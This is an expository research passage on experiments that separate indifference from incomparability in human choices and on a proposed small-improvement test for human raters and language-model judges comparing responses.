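Messerli and Reuter then tested whether people treat the options in a hard case as strictly incomparable or as roughly comparable, a category in which the researchers include Chang's parity. In Study 3, they asked 155 people to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an architect. The 71 who answered "neither better nor worse" then said how many additional holidays, from 0 to 21, one of the professions would have to offer for them to choose it. The researchers assigned 36 of them to the question about law and 35 to the one about architecture. Everyone also rated the importance of holidays on a scale from −10 to +10.

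Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if two careers are strictly incomparable, no number of holidays can make one the better career. A person who switches must therefore be choosing the holidays for their own sake, and someone who values holidays highly should need fewer of them. Strict incomparability thus predicts a negative correlation between the importance of holidays and the number required. If the careers are roughly comparable, the number should depend mainly on how rough the comparison is, so they expected little or no correlation.

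On average, people asked for 9.1 days. The correlation between importance and the number of days was −0.07, which was not statistically significant, and importance explained only 0.4% of the variation. Messerli and Reuter take this as evidence for rough comparability, though they acknowledge that a null result does not prove there is no correlation and that they studied only one hard case.

Rough comparability also predicts a negative correlation. Suppose law must gain 12 points of value before it is clearly better than architecture. A person who values each extra day of holiday at 3 points would need about 4 days, and a person who values it at 1 point would need about 12. The correlation would disappear only if people who valued holidays more also made rougher comparisons, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. The missing correlation is therefore as much a problem for rough comparability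 as for strict incomparability.

More likely, the study could not detect the correlation. With 71 people, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.30 to +0.17. The importance question asked about holidays in general, not about the value of one more day on top of a normal allowance. Some people may also have named a high number because they were imagining a negotiation. If the options were strictly incomparable, some people might have thought that no number of holidays would be enough, but they still had to give a number between 0 and 21.

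In the same study, people asked for an average of 11.4 extra days of holiday to choose law but only 7.0 to choose architecture, a difference unlikely to be due to chance differences between the groups. If the careers were strictly incomparable and people were choosing only on the basis of the holidays, the two averages should have been about the same. The difference suggests that many participants leaned towards architecture even though they had called the careers "neither better nor worse". However, they may have assumed that lawyers work longer hours and so need more time off. A better test would ask each person for both numbers, measure separately how much they value an extra day, and let them answer that no number would be enough.

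## Experiments that separate indifference from inability to compare

Messerli and Reuter asked about hypothetical careers, but economists have looked for the same distinction in choices people make for real prizes. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that an observer may be able to tell from a person's choices whether she is indifferent between two options or indecisive, meaning unable to compare them.

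### Reversals between menus

Under the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, the usual standard of consistent choice, someone who selects A and rejects B from one menu should not select B from another menu that contains A. Eliaz and Ok relax this axiom and treat some violations of it as signs of indecisiveness.

Suppose a rater may select more than one response from a menu, and selects every response that no other on the menu beats. She sees the plain warm answer about the dog (x), its improved version (x+) and the exact answer (y).

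| Menu | Selected if x and y are equally good | Selected if y is incomparable with x and x+ |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | Both | Both |
| x, x+ | x+ | x+ |
| x+, y | x+ | Both |
| x, x+, y | x+ | x+ and y |

If x and y are equally good, she always selects both or rejects both. If they are incomparable, she rejects x and selects y from the last menu, although she selected x from the first menu, where y was also available. This reversal expresses the small-improvement argument through choices. The reversal is evidence of incomparability only if she may select several responses, because being forced to pick one of two equally good responses at random can also produce reversals.

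In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou explains that the method works only if, for every pair the person cannot compare, the list includes a third option that she ranks above or below one of them but cannot compare with the other. Among incomplete rankings with at least one indifference, none meet this condition with three options, 54 of 85 do with four, and about 80% do with six.

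A reversal rules out indifference, but even on a suitable list, two options that a person always selects together might be incomparable, because indifference and incomparability can both lead to that choice. A threshold could also produce the choices in the right-hand column, just as it can produce cycles under forced choice.

In 2018, Gerasimou proposed another way to distinguish indifference from inability to compare when people may decline to choose. It uses the deferral model from the headset experiments but allows for indifference. In this model, a person who is indifferent between two options selects both or rejects both, while a person who cannot compare them selects neither when both are available. The two states therefore produce different behavior, provided that people do defer when they cannot compare.

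### Paying to postpone

An observer can infer complete preferences directly from choices, as Danan notes in *Dissertation Abstract* (2005), but people whose preferences may have gaps need some way to show where the gaps are. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants postpone a choice for a fee. Bouacida reports in *Identifying Choice Correspondences* (2021) that these participants chose between a lottery and guaranteed sums of money, and that a significant proportion postponed.

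An indifferent person gains nothing by waiting, so she should choose at once and avoid the fee. Paying the fee is therefore a sign of incompleteness. Testing several cash amounts can strengthen this evidence. Suppose someone prefers the lottery to £6, prefers £9 to the lottery, and pays to postpone at both £7 and £8. She cannot be indifferent at both amounts, because £8 is better than £7. A small threshold for noticing differences is also a less likely explanation here than in a survey without a fee, since a difference too small to notice is hardly worth paying for.

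But people may pay to wait for other reasons. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), an earlier version of Gerasimou's paper, notes that researchers who use this method rely on models of preference for flexibility. A person who can rank the lottery and the cash today might pay to keep both options open because she expects her finances or mood to change. A small fee, like the one Costa-Gomes and colleagues charged for deferring, may also fail to stop people from deferring out of carelessness or habit.

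### Leaving the choice to chance

Another method lets people leave the decision to a random device. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) ran three experiments in which participants chose between a risky lottery, with known odds, and an ambiguous one, with unknown odds. Participants could also leave the choice to the device, and Bouacida reports that a significant proportion did.

Delegating once is consistent with both indifference and inability to compare, since an indifferent person does not mind which option she gets. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* therefore says only that certain patterns of randomized choice can reveal incompleteness. Improving one option and asking again would produce the most useful pattern. If a person delegates when the risky lottery has a 40% chance of winning, and again when it has a 50% chance, she cannot have been indifferent both times.

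Someone who chooses to randomize might simply like randomizing, though. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, point out that people can use a random device to eliminate ambiguity. Suppose a bag holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and a person can bet on either color. Tossing a coin to pick the color gives her exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the bag. If she dislikes unknown odds, she would prefer the toss to either bet, even after a small improvement to one of them. In Cettolin and Riedl's pairs, one lottery already had known odds, so a toss would have removed only part of the ambiguity.

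Two related experiments have similar problems. Ong and Qiu (2018) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and asked participants what they would pay to randomize their choice. Bouacida argues that paying makes sense only if preferences are incomplete, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay. But a person might also pay to avoid responsibility for an unkind offer or a rejection. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question several times, and some changed their answers even though they knew the question was the same. These changes might reflect indecision, indifference or a deliberate wish to randomize.

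### Paying for estimated preferences

Nielsen and Rigotti directly asked participants how they ranked pairs of gambles. The prizes depended on whether an online dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. A gamble written as (14, 2) pays $14 if the word is not a verb and $2 if it is. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them.

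Experimenters need a way to pay participants who answer "I don't know". If that answer yields a randomly chosen gamble, people who like randomizing may choose it. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would use their answers to predict which of two *other* gambles they would prefer, and that they would receive the predicted favorite. The algorithm would not use "I don't know" answers, but a made-up preference might make its prediction less accurate.

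For each of two fixed gambles, (9, 11) and (14, 2), the algorithm kept a set of better gambles and a set of worse ones, each starting with ten random gambles. When a participant preferred some gamble to the fixed one, the algorithm replaced a member of the better set with a slightly more generous version of the preferred gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that participants could have manipulated this procedure. Someone who believed that the better set already contained excellent gambles would have done best to hide her preferences. They think this unlikely, partly because only 27% of participants opened the detailed explanation, and those who did were about 10 percentage points *more* likely to report incompleteness.

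In the main experiment, 501 people recruited online compared 25 gambles with each fixed gamble. Although 39% of them answered "I don't know" at least once, that answer made up only 2.2% of comparisons with (9, 11) and 3.3% of those with (14, 2). "Exactly the same" made up a little under 5% in each case.

The two figures differ so much partly because a person had to say "I don't know" only once in about 50 answers to be counted in the 39%. With fewer questions, that percentage would have been lower. But if everyone had been equally likely to say "I don't know" on every comparison, about 74% of people would have said it at least once, so a minority gave a disproportionate share of these answers.

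A follow-up with 200 new participants helps to judge whether 2–3% could be noise. Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the prizes behind symbols, written here as x and y, each standing for an amount between $0 and $20.

| Comparison | Ranked one higher | Exactly the same | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, against (9, 11) | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Main experiment, against (14, 2) | 92% | 5% | 3% |
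| (14, x) and (14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| (14, x) and (8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| (14, x) and (14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Two gambles with prizes given as long formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Another such pair | 39% | 11% | 51% |

The third and fourth rows have obvious answers, yet 3% of people said they did not know, as many as in the main experiment. The overall rate therefore does not prove that anyone found the gambles incomparable. The pattern of the answers is better evidence. People tended to say "I don't know" about gambles that were far from the fixed one, and "exactly the same" about nearby ones. They were slowest when they said they did not know. Other participants changed their minds most often on the questions that drew the most "I don't know" answers.

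The row with x and y shows that people can also say they don't know their ranking because they lack a fact. Over a third gave this answer about these two gambles, but revealing x and y would have settled the matter. In the main experiment, the missing fact could have been the chance of a verb. Among participants who were unsure of that chance, 42% reported incompleteness, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told other participants the probability, the percentage stayed about the same. They conclude that most of the incompleteness came from unsettled attitudes to risk.

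The same 501 people also compared the same gambles under forced choice, where they violated transitivity far more often. The pairs they had called equal or could not rank explained about a third of these violations. This is one of the few comparisons of formats that holds both the people and the options fixed. 94% of participants ranked some pair one way in one format and the opposite way in the other. Counting these reversals as incompleteness raises the rate of incompleteness from about 3% of comparisons to 16%. But Nielsen and Rigotti accept that a reversal may be a mistake, so the higher figure mixes incompleteness with error.

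### Selecting several gift cards

In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, 282 participants saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles, each worth £20, and could select more than one bundle from a menu. Half had to select at least one, while the other half could also answer "I'm not choosing now". The experiment did not ask participants to describe their state of mind.

Each participant received a bundle from one randomly drawn menu. Those who had selected every bundle on it got one at random plus £2.40. Others made a final choice and kept the £2.40 if it matched their earlier selection, but only £1.20 if it did not. Those who had deferred got £2.10, so deferring cost 30p. On a menu of two, this gives people a reason not to select both unless they would be content with either. But an indecisive person might also be content with a random draw, so selecting both does not prove indifference. On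 larger menus, she could also select an inferior bundle without losing money, as long as she did not select the whole menu.

After Gerasimou excluded nine people who always deferred or always selected everything, the answers were as follows.

| Bundles on the menu | Forced: one / several | Free: one / several / deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 83.8% / 16.2% | 74.5% / 13.5% / 12.0% |
| Three | 46.2% / 53.8% | 44.7% / 48.5% / 6.9% |
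| Four | 28.5% / 71.5% | 33.5% / 62.8% / 3.7% |

On pairs, the deferral option reduced single selections by about 9 percentage points and double selections by less than 3. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who deferred on a pair would mostly have selected a single option under the forced format, even though they could have selected both. Evidently, people do not always report a tie when they would rather not decide. On the larger menus, deferrals seem to have replaced selections of several bundles instead.

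Gerasimou then tested whether complete preferences or one of the two kinds of incomplete preferences described earlier came closest to each person's 50 answers. An answer scored 0 if it matched the model's prediction exactly, 1 if it shared no bundle with the prediction, and a fraction if the two partly overlapped. For example, selecting only one of two equally good bundles scored one half. A total of 5 or less counted as a good fit. No simulated random chooser scored below 13.

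According to the 2026 data release for *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, about 55% of participants fit one of the models well, with 33% best matched by complete preferences and 22% by incomplete ones. In the 2024 version of the paper, 37 people fit the model in which people defer when undecided, and 30 of them were also indifferent between at least one pair of options. Another 23 fit the model in which people choose every option that no other option beats, and 16 of them had preferences that allow Eliaz and Ok's distinction. Gerasimou describes this as the first empirical evidence for either way of separating indifference from indecision.

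The labels for individuals are less reliable than these figures suggest. When Gerasimou fitted the models separately to each half of the session, only 15 of the 74 well-matched people in the free group had the same best model in both halves and overall. Seventeen moved from incomplete preferences to complete ones, perhaps because they worked out what they wanted as they went along. Eight moved the other way. In the forced group, where only two of the models had much to explain, 50 of 77 kept the same label. Some people who fit no model may have been choosing the first bundle that seemed good enough. Gerasimou estimates that 21 participants did this, and the forced group was more likely to choose bundles near the top of the list.

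Forcing also made people less consistent, although both groups could select several bundles. In the free group, 13% of participants made no inconsistent selections, compared with 4% in the forced group. As with the headsets, part of the free group's advantage may come from skipping the hardest menus.

### Paying for every option selected

Bouacida tried to make indifferent people reveal all their best options. In most earlier experiments, selecting several options cost something, so an indifferent person did best to name one. Bouacida paid a one-cent bonus for selecting every option on a menu and proportionally less for selecting fewer. One of the selected options was then drawn at random. In a laboratory experiment with 214 participants, the options were four paid tasks: adding numbers, checking spelling, copying text and a memory exercise. Most participants saw all 11 possible menus with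 and without the bonus.

Selecting several tasks counts as indifference, but the bonus can also lead someone with a weak preference to select several. On a menu of two, selecting the second task earns an extra half cent, which may outweigh a slight dislike of copying. Without a bonus, an indifferent person has no reason to select both. The selections with the bonus should therefore include all of a person's best tasks and perhaps some others, while the selections without it may omit some of the best ones. If the two sets of selections match on every menu, they identify the person's best tasks exactly, as happened for 18% of participants. For another 40%, the selections without the bonus were always part of the selections with it, which gives lower and upper limits on the set of best tasks.

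Fifty-four percent of selections contained several tasks. Bouacida concludes that indifference was widespread, but some of this apparent indifference may have been ignorance of the tasks. Participants learned about the tasks from a sentence, a video or a practice session, and those with more information had stricter preferences. Many selections still contained several tasks after practice.

Bouacida's design has no separate answer for "cannot compare", so the only way to look for incompleteness was to test whether a model with gaps in preferences explained more selections than a model without them. The model with gaps did not explain more. A model with one complete ranking, applied more or less strictly depending on the menu, fit 96% of participants' selections. This varying strictness resembles a threshold that changes from menu to menu.

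Only 40% of people satisfied the Weak Axiom with the bonus, compared with 57% of those who had to select exactly one task. People who can select several tasks have more ways to violate the axiom. With four tasks, a person who chose at random would satisfy it once in 864 attempts if she had to select exactly one task each time, and about once in 350,000 if she could select any number.

### Why the estimates differ

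These experiments report different rates of incompleteness, partly because they count different things. Nielsen and Rigotti's 39% is the proportion of people who said "I don't know" at least once. The comparable figure for Gerasimou's free group is the 51% who deferred at least once. His 22% is the proportion whose whole set of answers fits a model of incomplete preferences better than one of complete preferences, which excludes many people who deferred once or twice.

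The rate of reported incompleteness also depends on the goods being compared. Two-prize gambles are about the simplest options there are, and a person can compare most of them by estimating what they are worth. A coffee shop and a bookshop are harder to compare this way because they satisfy different wants. Nielsen and Rigotti found that the proportion of people who reported incompleteness rose to 76% when some gambles were obscure, and they expect more complicated options to produce more of it. Two long answers to a question about a sick dog are much more complicated than their gambles, but we can't infer a rate for text from any of these figures. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers include. Nielsen and Rigotti chose many gambles because they expected people to find them hard to compare, and added others with an obvious winner.

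A fee for deferring lowers estimates of incomparability, because it discourages people who are only mildly unsure from deferring. A bonus for selecting several options raises estimates of indifference, because it encourages people to call unequal options equal. Nielsen and Rigotti's design charges nothing for an answer, which makes both honest and careless answers easier to give.

### Incentives that raters of text lack

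Most of these methods work because participants receive what they choose, but a rater of text receives neither response. If she had to pay to postpone a judgment, she would have no reason to do so, however hard the pair was. If skipping were free and she earned the same for every pair, she would have a reason to skip pairs that were merely long. Letting a coin decide would have no consequences for her either, so it would not show that she was content with both outcomes.

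Bouacida's bonus would make raters' selections less informative. His participants risked having to do a task they disliked if they selected too many, but a rater who earned half a cent for each extra response could select them all without loss. Gerasimou's format is easier to adapt, since raters can select several responses or decline to choose without any payment scheme. His incentives would not transfer, though, and without them the selections are only stated preferences.

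A developer could create an incentive like Nielsen and Rigotti's by telling a rater that her answers will train an assistant she will use, so that a made-up preference might give her a worse assistant. This would suit questions about her own taste, but not instructions to judge what some other user needs.

Nielsen and Rigotti's four answer options and their checks can be used without incentives. Raters should call two identical responses exactly the same and name a winner when one response is plainly better, so a high rate of "I don't know" on such pairs would suggest carelessness. Hard pairs have no known correct answer to check against. About half of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants ranked the obscure gambles or called them equal, and the researchers could not tell whether those people should have answered "I don't know".

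## Running a small-improvement test on model responses

For hard pairs, which have no correct label, the small-improvement test could partly check a rater's answer. No one seems to have published one on model responses, with human raters or language-model judges, though a study with human raters may exist under another name, such as "sweetening".

### Better and worse versions of one outcome

The closest experiment had language models compare statements about outcomes rather than responses. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took its statements from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which had found models' preferences largely coherent. For each statement, Opus 4.6 wrote three better versions and three worse ones. For the statement that a human is happy for ten minutes, the versions ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person had ever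 felt. After several checks, 100 of these seven-step ladders remained. Models in 16 configurations then made forced choices between the steps of each ladder, and between each step and 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder.

When comparing two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When each version is compared with the same fixed rival, a model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one, but only 59.5% of the seven-step curves met that standard. In one example from the *Incoherent Values?* website, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the levels of happiness with saving one alligator. It chose ordinary happiness less often than mild happiness, and the most intense happiness less often than the level just below it.

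Ajayi and colleagues interpret these dips as incoherence, because a model can prefer the better version to the worse one, the worse one to the rival, and the rival to the better one. Forced choices between incomparable options can also produce this cyclic triad. They also observe that the models chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1 instead of one half. This doesn't rule out random picks, because they set the models' temperature to 0, at which a model gives almost the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. The 20 trials for each pair used only two orders, ten trials each, so even a model without a stable preference could produce a win rate of 0 or 1.

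The measure also scores a model as fully coherent if it ignores the improvements, since a flat curve has no dips. Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on had the highest share of curves without dips, 80.1%. Yet its average curve was notably flat, and only 58.0% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest figure of any configuration. A curve that is flat near 0 or 1 may only mean that the rival is far better or far worse. A small-improvement test is meant to detect curves that stay flat near one half, which the measure would count as coherent.

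Reasoning raised the share of curves without dips by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their dips probably came from hasty answers rather than lasting gaps in preference. But in GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning lowered the share from 79.5% to 70.7%. Dips were much more common for statements about religion and personal freedom than for statements about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, but the same pattern would appear if the options on some topics were harder to compare.

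### The near-copy confound

Ajayi and colleagues argue that ambiguity in the ladders cannot explain the dips, because the models ordered the versions correctly when they compared them side by side. But an improvement that is obvious when comparing two near copies can be hard to see when comparing one of them with a less similar response.

Let x be the warm answer about the dog with kidney disease and y the exact one. Let x+ be the warm answer with a useful sentence added, telling the owner to keep fresh water available at all times. That sentence is the only difference between x and x+, so a rater will spot it immediately. But it is one of dozens of differences between x+ and y, so she might not favor x+ over y even if x and y were exactly equal in quality.

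A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the rater perceives the true difference in quality plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ (the noise). If x+ is better than its rival by d, it wins a forced choice with probability

P(x+ wins) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Let the improvement be 0.5. If the noise is 0.25 when she compares two near copies, x+ beats x with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If the noise is 2 when she compares two very different responses, x+ beats y with probability Φ(0.25), or 60%. The improvement is equally large in both comparisons, and nothing is incomparable.

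About 200 judgments give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% win rate and an even split, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Raising the chance of detection to 95% takes about 320. With 50 judgments, the result would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

Annotation studies are often smaller than this. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), one annotator per language compared 50 pairs of machine translations. The statistical test left out ties, as is standard. The Bengali annotator called 48.9% of the pairs ties, which left only 23 judgments to test. A sample of that size can reveal a large difference, such as the one for traditional Chinese, where the annotator preferred the new system in 68% of pairs and the old one in 8%. But 23 judgments would almost certainly miss a shift from 50% to 60%.

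Each verdict on a close pair carries little information. Brocai and Becker show that, in the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood (a measure of how well the model fits the data) by exactly the gap in strength between the two items.

A larger improvement is easier to detect. The next table uses the same noise levels and again assumes that x and y are equally good.

| Size of improvement | Wins against x | Wins against y | Judgments needed to detect the effect against y |
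|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 55% | About 790 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 60% | About 200 |
| 1 | Over 99% | 69% | About 50 |
| 2 | Over 99% | 84% | About 15 |

The improvement has to be large enough for raters to see but small enough to leave incomparable responses incomparable, and no one knows in advance whether any size meets both requirements.

A flat result is also hard to interpret. If x+ beats y in exactly 100 of 200 judgments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%. That rules out the 60% predicted for a noise level of 2. But if the noise level were 5, x+ should win 54% of the time, and detecting that would take about 1,200 judgments. For any number of judgments, some higher noise level would still fit the data. Researchers therefore need a separate estimate of how well raters can see the improvement when the two texts look very different.

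Disagreement between raters can also look like noise. Suppose every rater has a firm opinion on how much better or worse y is than x, and these opinions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2. Improving x by 0.5 changes the choice only for raters who had put y ahead by less than 0.5, about 10% of them. The pooled win rate rises from 50% to 60%, as in the noise model, although no individual rater's choice is noisy. Asking each rater more than once can distinguish disagreement from noise, because raters with firm opinions would repeat their answers.

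### A proposed protocol

The design below follows from the small-improvement argument and from these problems. It is a proposal, not an established method, though other studies have used several of its parts.

1. **Write the improvements.** Start with two responses, x and y, that raters have declined to rank. Add the same useful sentence to both, which gives x+ and y+. Then write larger improvements, such as three useful sentences and a full paragraph.
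2. **Confirm them.** Check that raters prefer x+ to x and y+ to y.
3. **Test across the pair.** Compare x with y, x+ with y, and y+ with x, at every size of improvement.
4. **Add controls.** Include two identical copies of x, and a reworded version of x, called r here, that is just as good but looks as different from x as y does. Compare r with both x and x+.
5. **Swap positions.** Show each pair in both orders and store both verdicts.
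6. **Repeat.** Ask the same raters again after a gap, with unrelated pairs in between, and keep each rater's answers separate.

The advice about water suits the first step because it doesn't make the warm answer more exact or the exact answer warmer. Adding blood values to the warm answer would make it more like y, so the rater would be making a different comparison.

The second step matters because an improvement can be too small to notice even between nearly identical responses. Zhao and colleagues' annotators almost never preferred an answer that was only slightly more specific, but they usually noticed when an answer left out a step. A useful improvement should be closer in size to that omission. Ajayi and colleagues had people revise 35 ladders, including some that changed more than one valued property or relied on adjectives to mark a difference. GPT-5.5 then compared all 21 pairs of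 versions on each ladder in both orders, argued for and against each step being a real improvement, and ranked all seven versions. These checks reduced the set from 146 ladders to 100.

Testing in both directions rules out the simplest explanations of a failed improvement. If x+ does not beat y, y may have been better than x by more than the improvement was worth. In that case, y+ should easily beat x. A single threshold for all pairs also cannot explain both improvements failing, as long as x+ beats x and y+ beats y.

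Comparing identical copies measures how strongly raters favor one position. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,600 such comparisons, 1,200 with Claude and 400 with DeepSeek. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested trade-offs by language models and included a similar control, a level with no stimulus, to check that models were not just reacting to keywords. Since x+ is longer than x, researchers should also try a version of x with an added sentence that says nothing new. When Zhao and colleagues tested citations, they included a length control and found that length did not explain the full effect.

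The reworded copy, r, addresses the near-copy confound. It should keep the content and warmth of x but use different sentences, in a different order and layout. If raters choose x+ over r far more often than over y, the difference in wording is not what hides the improvement in the comparison with y. Writing a copy of equal quality is difficult, and an even split between x and r would not prove that they are equal. Zhao and colleagues took 200 naturally worded pairs whose final answers matched, and both annotators judged only 183 equivalent. *Utility Engineering* found that models' rankings stayed highly correlated after translation and changes to capitalization, punctuation and spacing. That is encouraging, but a high correlation across a whole ranking still allows many close neighbors to switch places.

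At 200 judgments per comparison, the test takes 1,200 judgments for one pair of responses and one size of improvement. The six comparisons are x with y, x+ with y, y+ with x, x with r, x+ with r, and the identical copies. Researchers could spread the judgments over many similar pairs, but the average would not show whether some pairs were equal and others incomparable. They would also need more than 200 judgments per comparison if each rater gave several, because answers from one person are not independent.

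Model judges make judgments easy to collect, but repeating a prompt 200 times does not provide 200 independent judgments. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* made repeats more informative by varying the wording of the question as well as the order and labels. Researchers could also read the judge's probabilities directly. Wang and colleagues found that the average of a judge's distribution consistently outperformed its most likely verdict. The average could show a small shift toward x+ that leaves the most likely verdict unchanged, provided that the probabilities do not mainly reflect position.

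Results from repeated trials should be kept separate for models too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), pooling a model's answers produced a transitive ranking that matched none of its individual sets of choices. A judge that switches between complete rankings, some favoring warmth and others exactness, could split evenly between x and y and barely respond to the extra sentence. If it keeps one ranking for a whole session, the separate records would show a consistent ranking within each session.

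### What each explanation predicts

The table below assumes forced choices, no position bias, and enough judgments to estimate each win rate. It also assumes that a rater guesses when the difference between two responses is below her threshold. In every row, x+ beats x and y+ beats y. A dagger marks results that fit at least two explanations, or that a study of ordinary size could not tell apart.

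| Explanation | x against y | x+ against y, and y+ against x | x+ against r | As the improvement grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, no noise | Even | Both improved responses win | x+ wins | They win at every size |
| One threshold for all pairs | Even | At least one improved response wins | x+ wins | Both win once the size is well past the threshold |
| Higher threshold when texts look different | Even | Both even † | Even † | Even, then both win † |
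| Equally good, more noise when texts look different | Even | Both slightly above even † | Slightly above even † | Gradual rise from the start |
| Incomparable, random picks | Even | Both even † | x+ wins | Even, then both win † |
| Incomparable, same rule every time | One-sided † | One-sided † | x+ wins | The favored style wins until the other is clearly better † |

In the last row, a rater who always picks the warm answer cannot be distinguished from one who thinks it is better. Forced choice therefore cannot identify suitable pairs for the test, so researchers should first look for pairs that raters leave unranked when allowed to.

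If x+ clearly beats r but neither x+ nor y+ does any better against the other response, incomparability is a better explanation than a general difficulty with unlike texts, but there are others. The rater may have a high threshold, or a lot of noise, only when weighing warmth against exactness. She might also believe that one answer is better but be unable to work out which, as several philosophers say of hard cases. The reworded copy is no harder to weigh than x itself, so it does not test for this.

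The last column helps a little, because noise predicts a gain from even the smallest improvement, whereas incomparability predicts no gain until the improvement is large. Detecting this difference requires many judgments of small improvements, since those judgments are the least informative. More data would not distinguish incomparability from a high threshold that applies only between warmth and exactness, because both predict no gain from small improvements.

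### Would a "cannot compare" button help?

Researchers could also let raters say that they cannot compare two responses. Work on rating indeterminacy suggests why this might tell researchers more than a forced choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, say that an item has rating indeterminacy when a rater could reasonably give it more than one rating because the criteria have several valid interpretations. They let raters select a "response set" of every answer they consider reasonable.

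Suppose 100 raters must choose between the warm answer and the exact one, and 50 choose each. Half may think only the warm answer could reasonably win, and the other half only the exact one. Or all 100 may consider both verdicts reasonable and pick at random. The forced choices are the same in both cases, but the response sets are different. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that researchers cannot generally recover response sets from forced choices, even if raters make no mistakes. The exception is a task whose options cover every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

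Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. Assumptions cannot safely replace response sets that nobody collected. In the earlier version's case study on toxic comments, the researchers had only forced choices, so they had to assume how often raters who had not chosen "toxic" would have accepted it as reasonable. Raising the assumed rate from 20% to 30% changed the best judge on one measure from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Mistral Small.

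A response set containing both "warm is better" and "exact is better" is usefully different from a tie, but it could mean the comparison is indeterminate rather than incomparable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two sources of indeterminacy. An instruction can be ambiguous because it lacks context, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept. Researchers could supply the context or define the concept and ask again. Pairs that raters still cannot rank are better candidates for a small-improvement test.

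Language models use such options unevenly. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between values such as privacy and truthfulness, and offered "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as separate answers. Together, these two made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends". When the models chose between actions in detailed dilemmas, Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, while the Llama models mostly picked a side. Much of the difference probably reflects how each model uses the labels, since the values themselves are unlikely to be equal for one model and incomparable for another to this extent.

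Allowing the extra answers still filtered out weak preferences. Mahajan and colleagues found that a ranking of the values based only on decisive answers predicted the models' forced choices in the dilemmas much better than one based on forced answers. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below because too few decisive answers remained.

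Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether a model uses such an option correctly. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, described a person's preferences and asked four models what followed from them. Some answers followed by transitivity, while others could not be determined because no chain of stated preferences linked the two items. The models also compared bundles of items when neither bundle was better item by item. They nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20, and they seldom said that they were making an assumption.

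Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" had mixed effects. On questions about individual items, it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize pairs that the stated preferences left open, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose it even when those preferences settled the question. Hosseini and colleagues studied gaps in the information given to a model, not incomparable values, but their results show that a "cannot compare" button needs control pairs on which it is the wrong answer.

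The small-improvement test can also check how raters use the button. If they use the labels as intended, adding the extra sentence should turn most "equally good" pairs into wins for x+, while most "cannot compare" pairs should keep that label. If the results are the same for both groups, the labels have not captured the intended distinction. The texts within pairs must be equally dissimilar in both groups. Otherwise the near-copy confound will return, because raters would probably mark pairs as equal more often when the texts are alike, and improvements are easier to see between similar texts.

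### Asking raters for reasons

If a rater who clicks "cannot compare" also explains why, conflicting reasons in the explanation do not prove that the two responses are incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates this with two bundles, one of three apples and four oranges and the other of one apple and seven oranges. Maximizing apples favors the first, and maximizing oranges favors the second. Yet someone who values an apple at one and a half oranges values both bundles at eight and a half oranges, so for her they are exactly equal. Likewise, the explanation "one is warmer and the other is more exact" is equally compatible with a tie, a slight preference or incomparability. The paper argues that, for the same reason, a language model's statement that a choice is hard does not show that it has identified incommensurable options.

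Stated reasons may also leave out part of what drives a preference. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared a full model of people's preferences with one limited to criteria that people can put into words. For both preferred and rejected items, no single stated property identified those on which the full model did better. This is indirect evidence about annotators, because it comes from a search for patterns in texts, not from raters' explanations of their own choices. Language models' explanations deserve at least as much caution. *Do large language models rank moral values?* cites evidence that models' stated values do not predict their later judgments.

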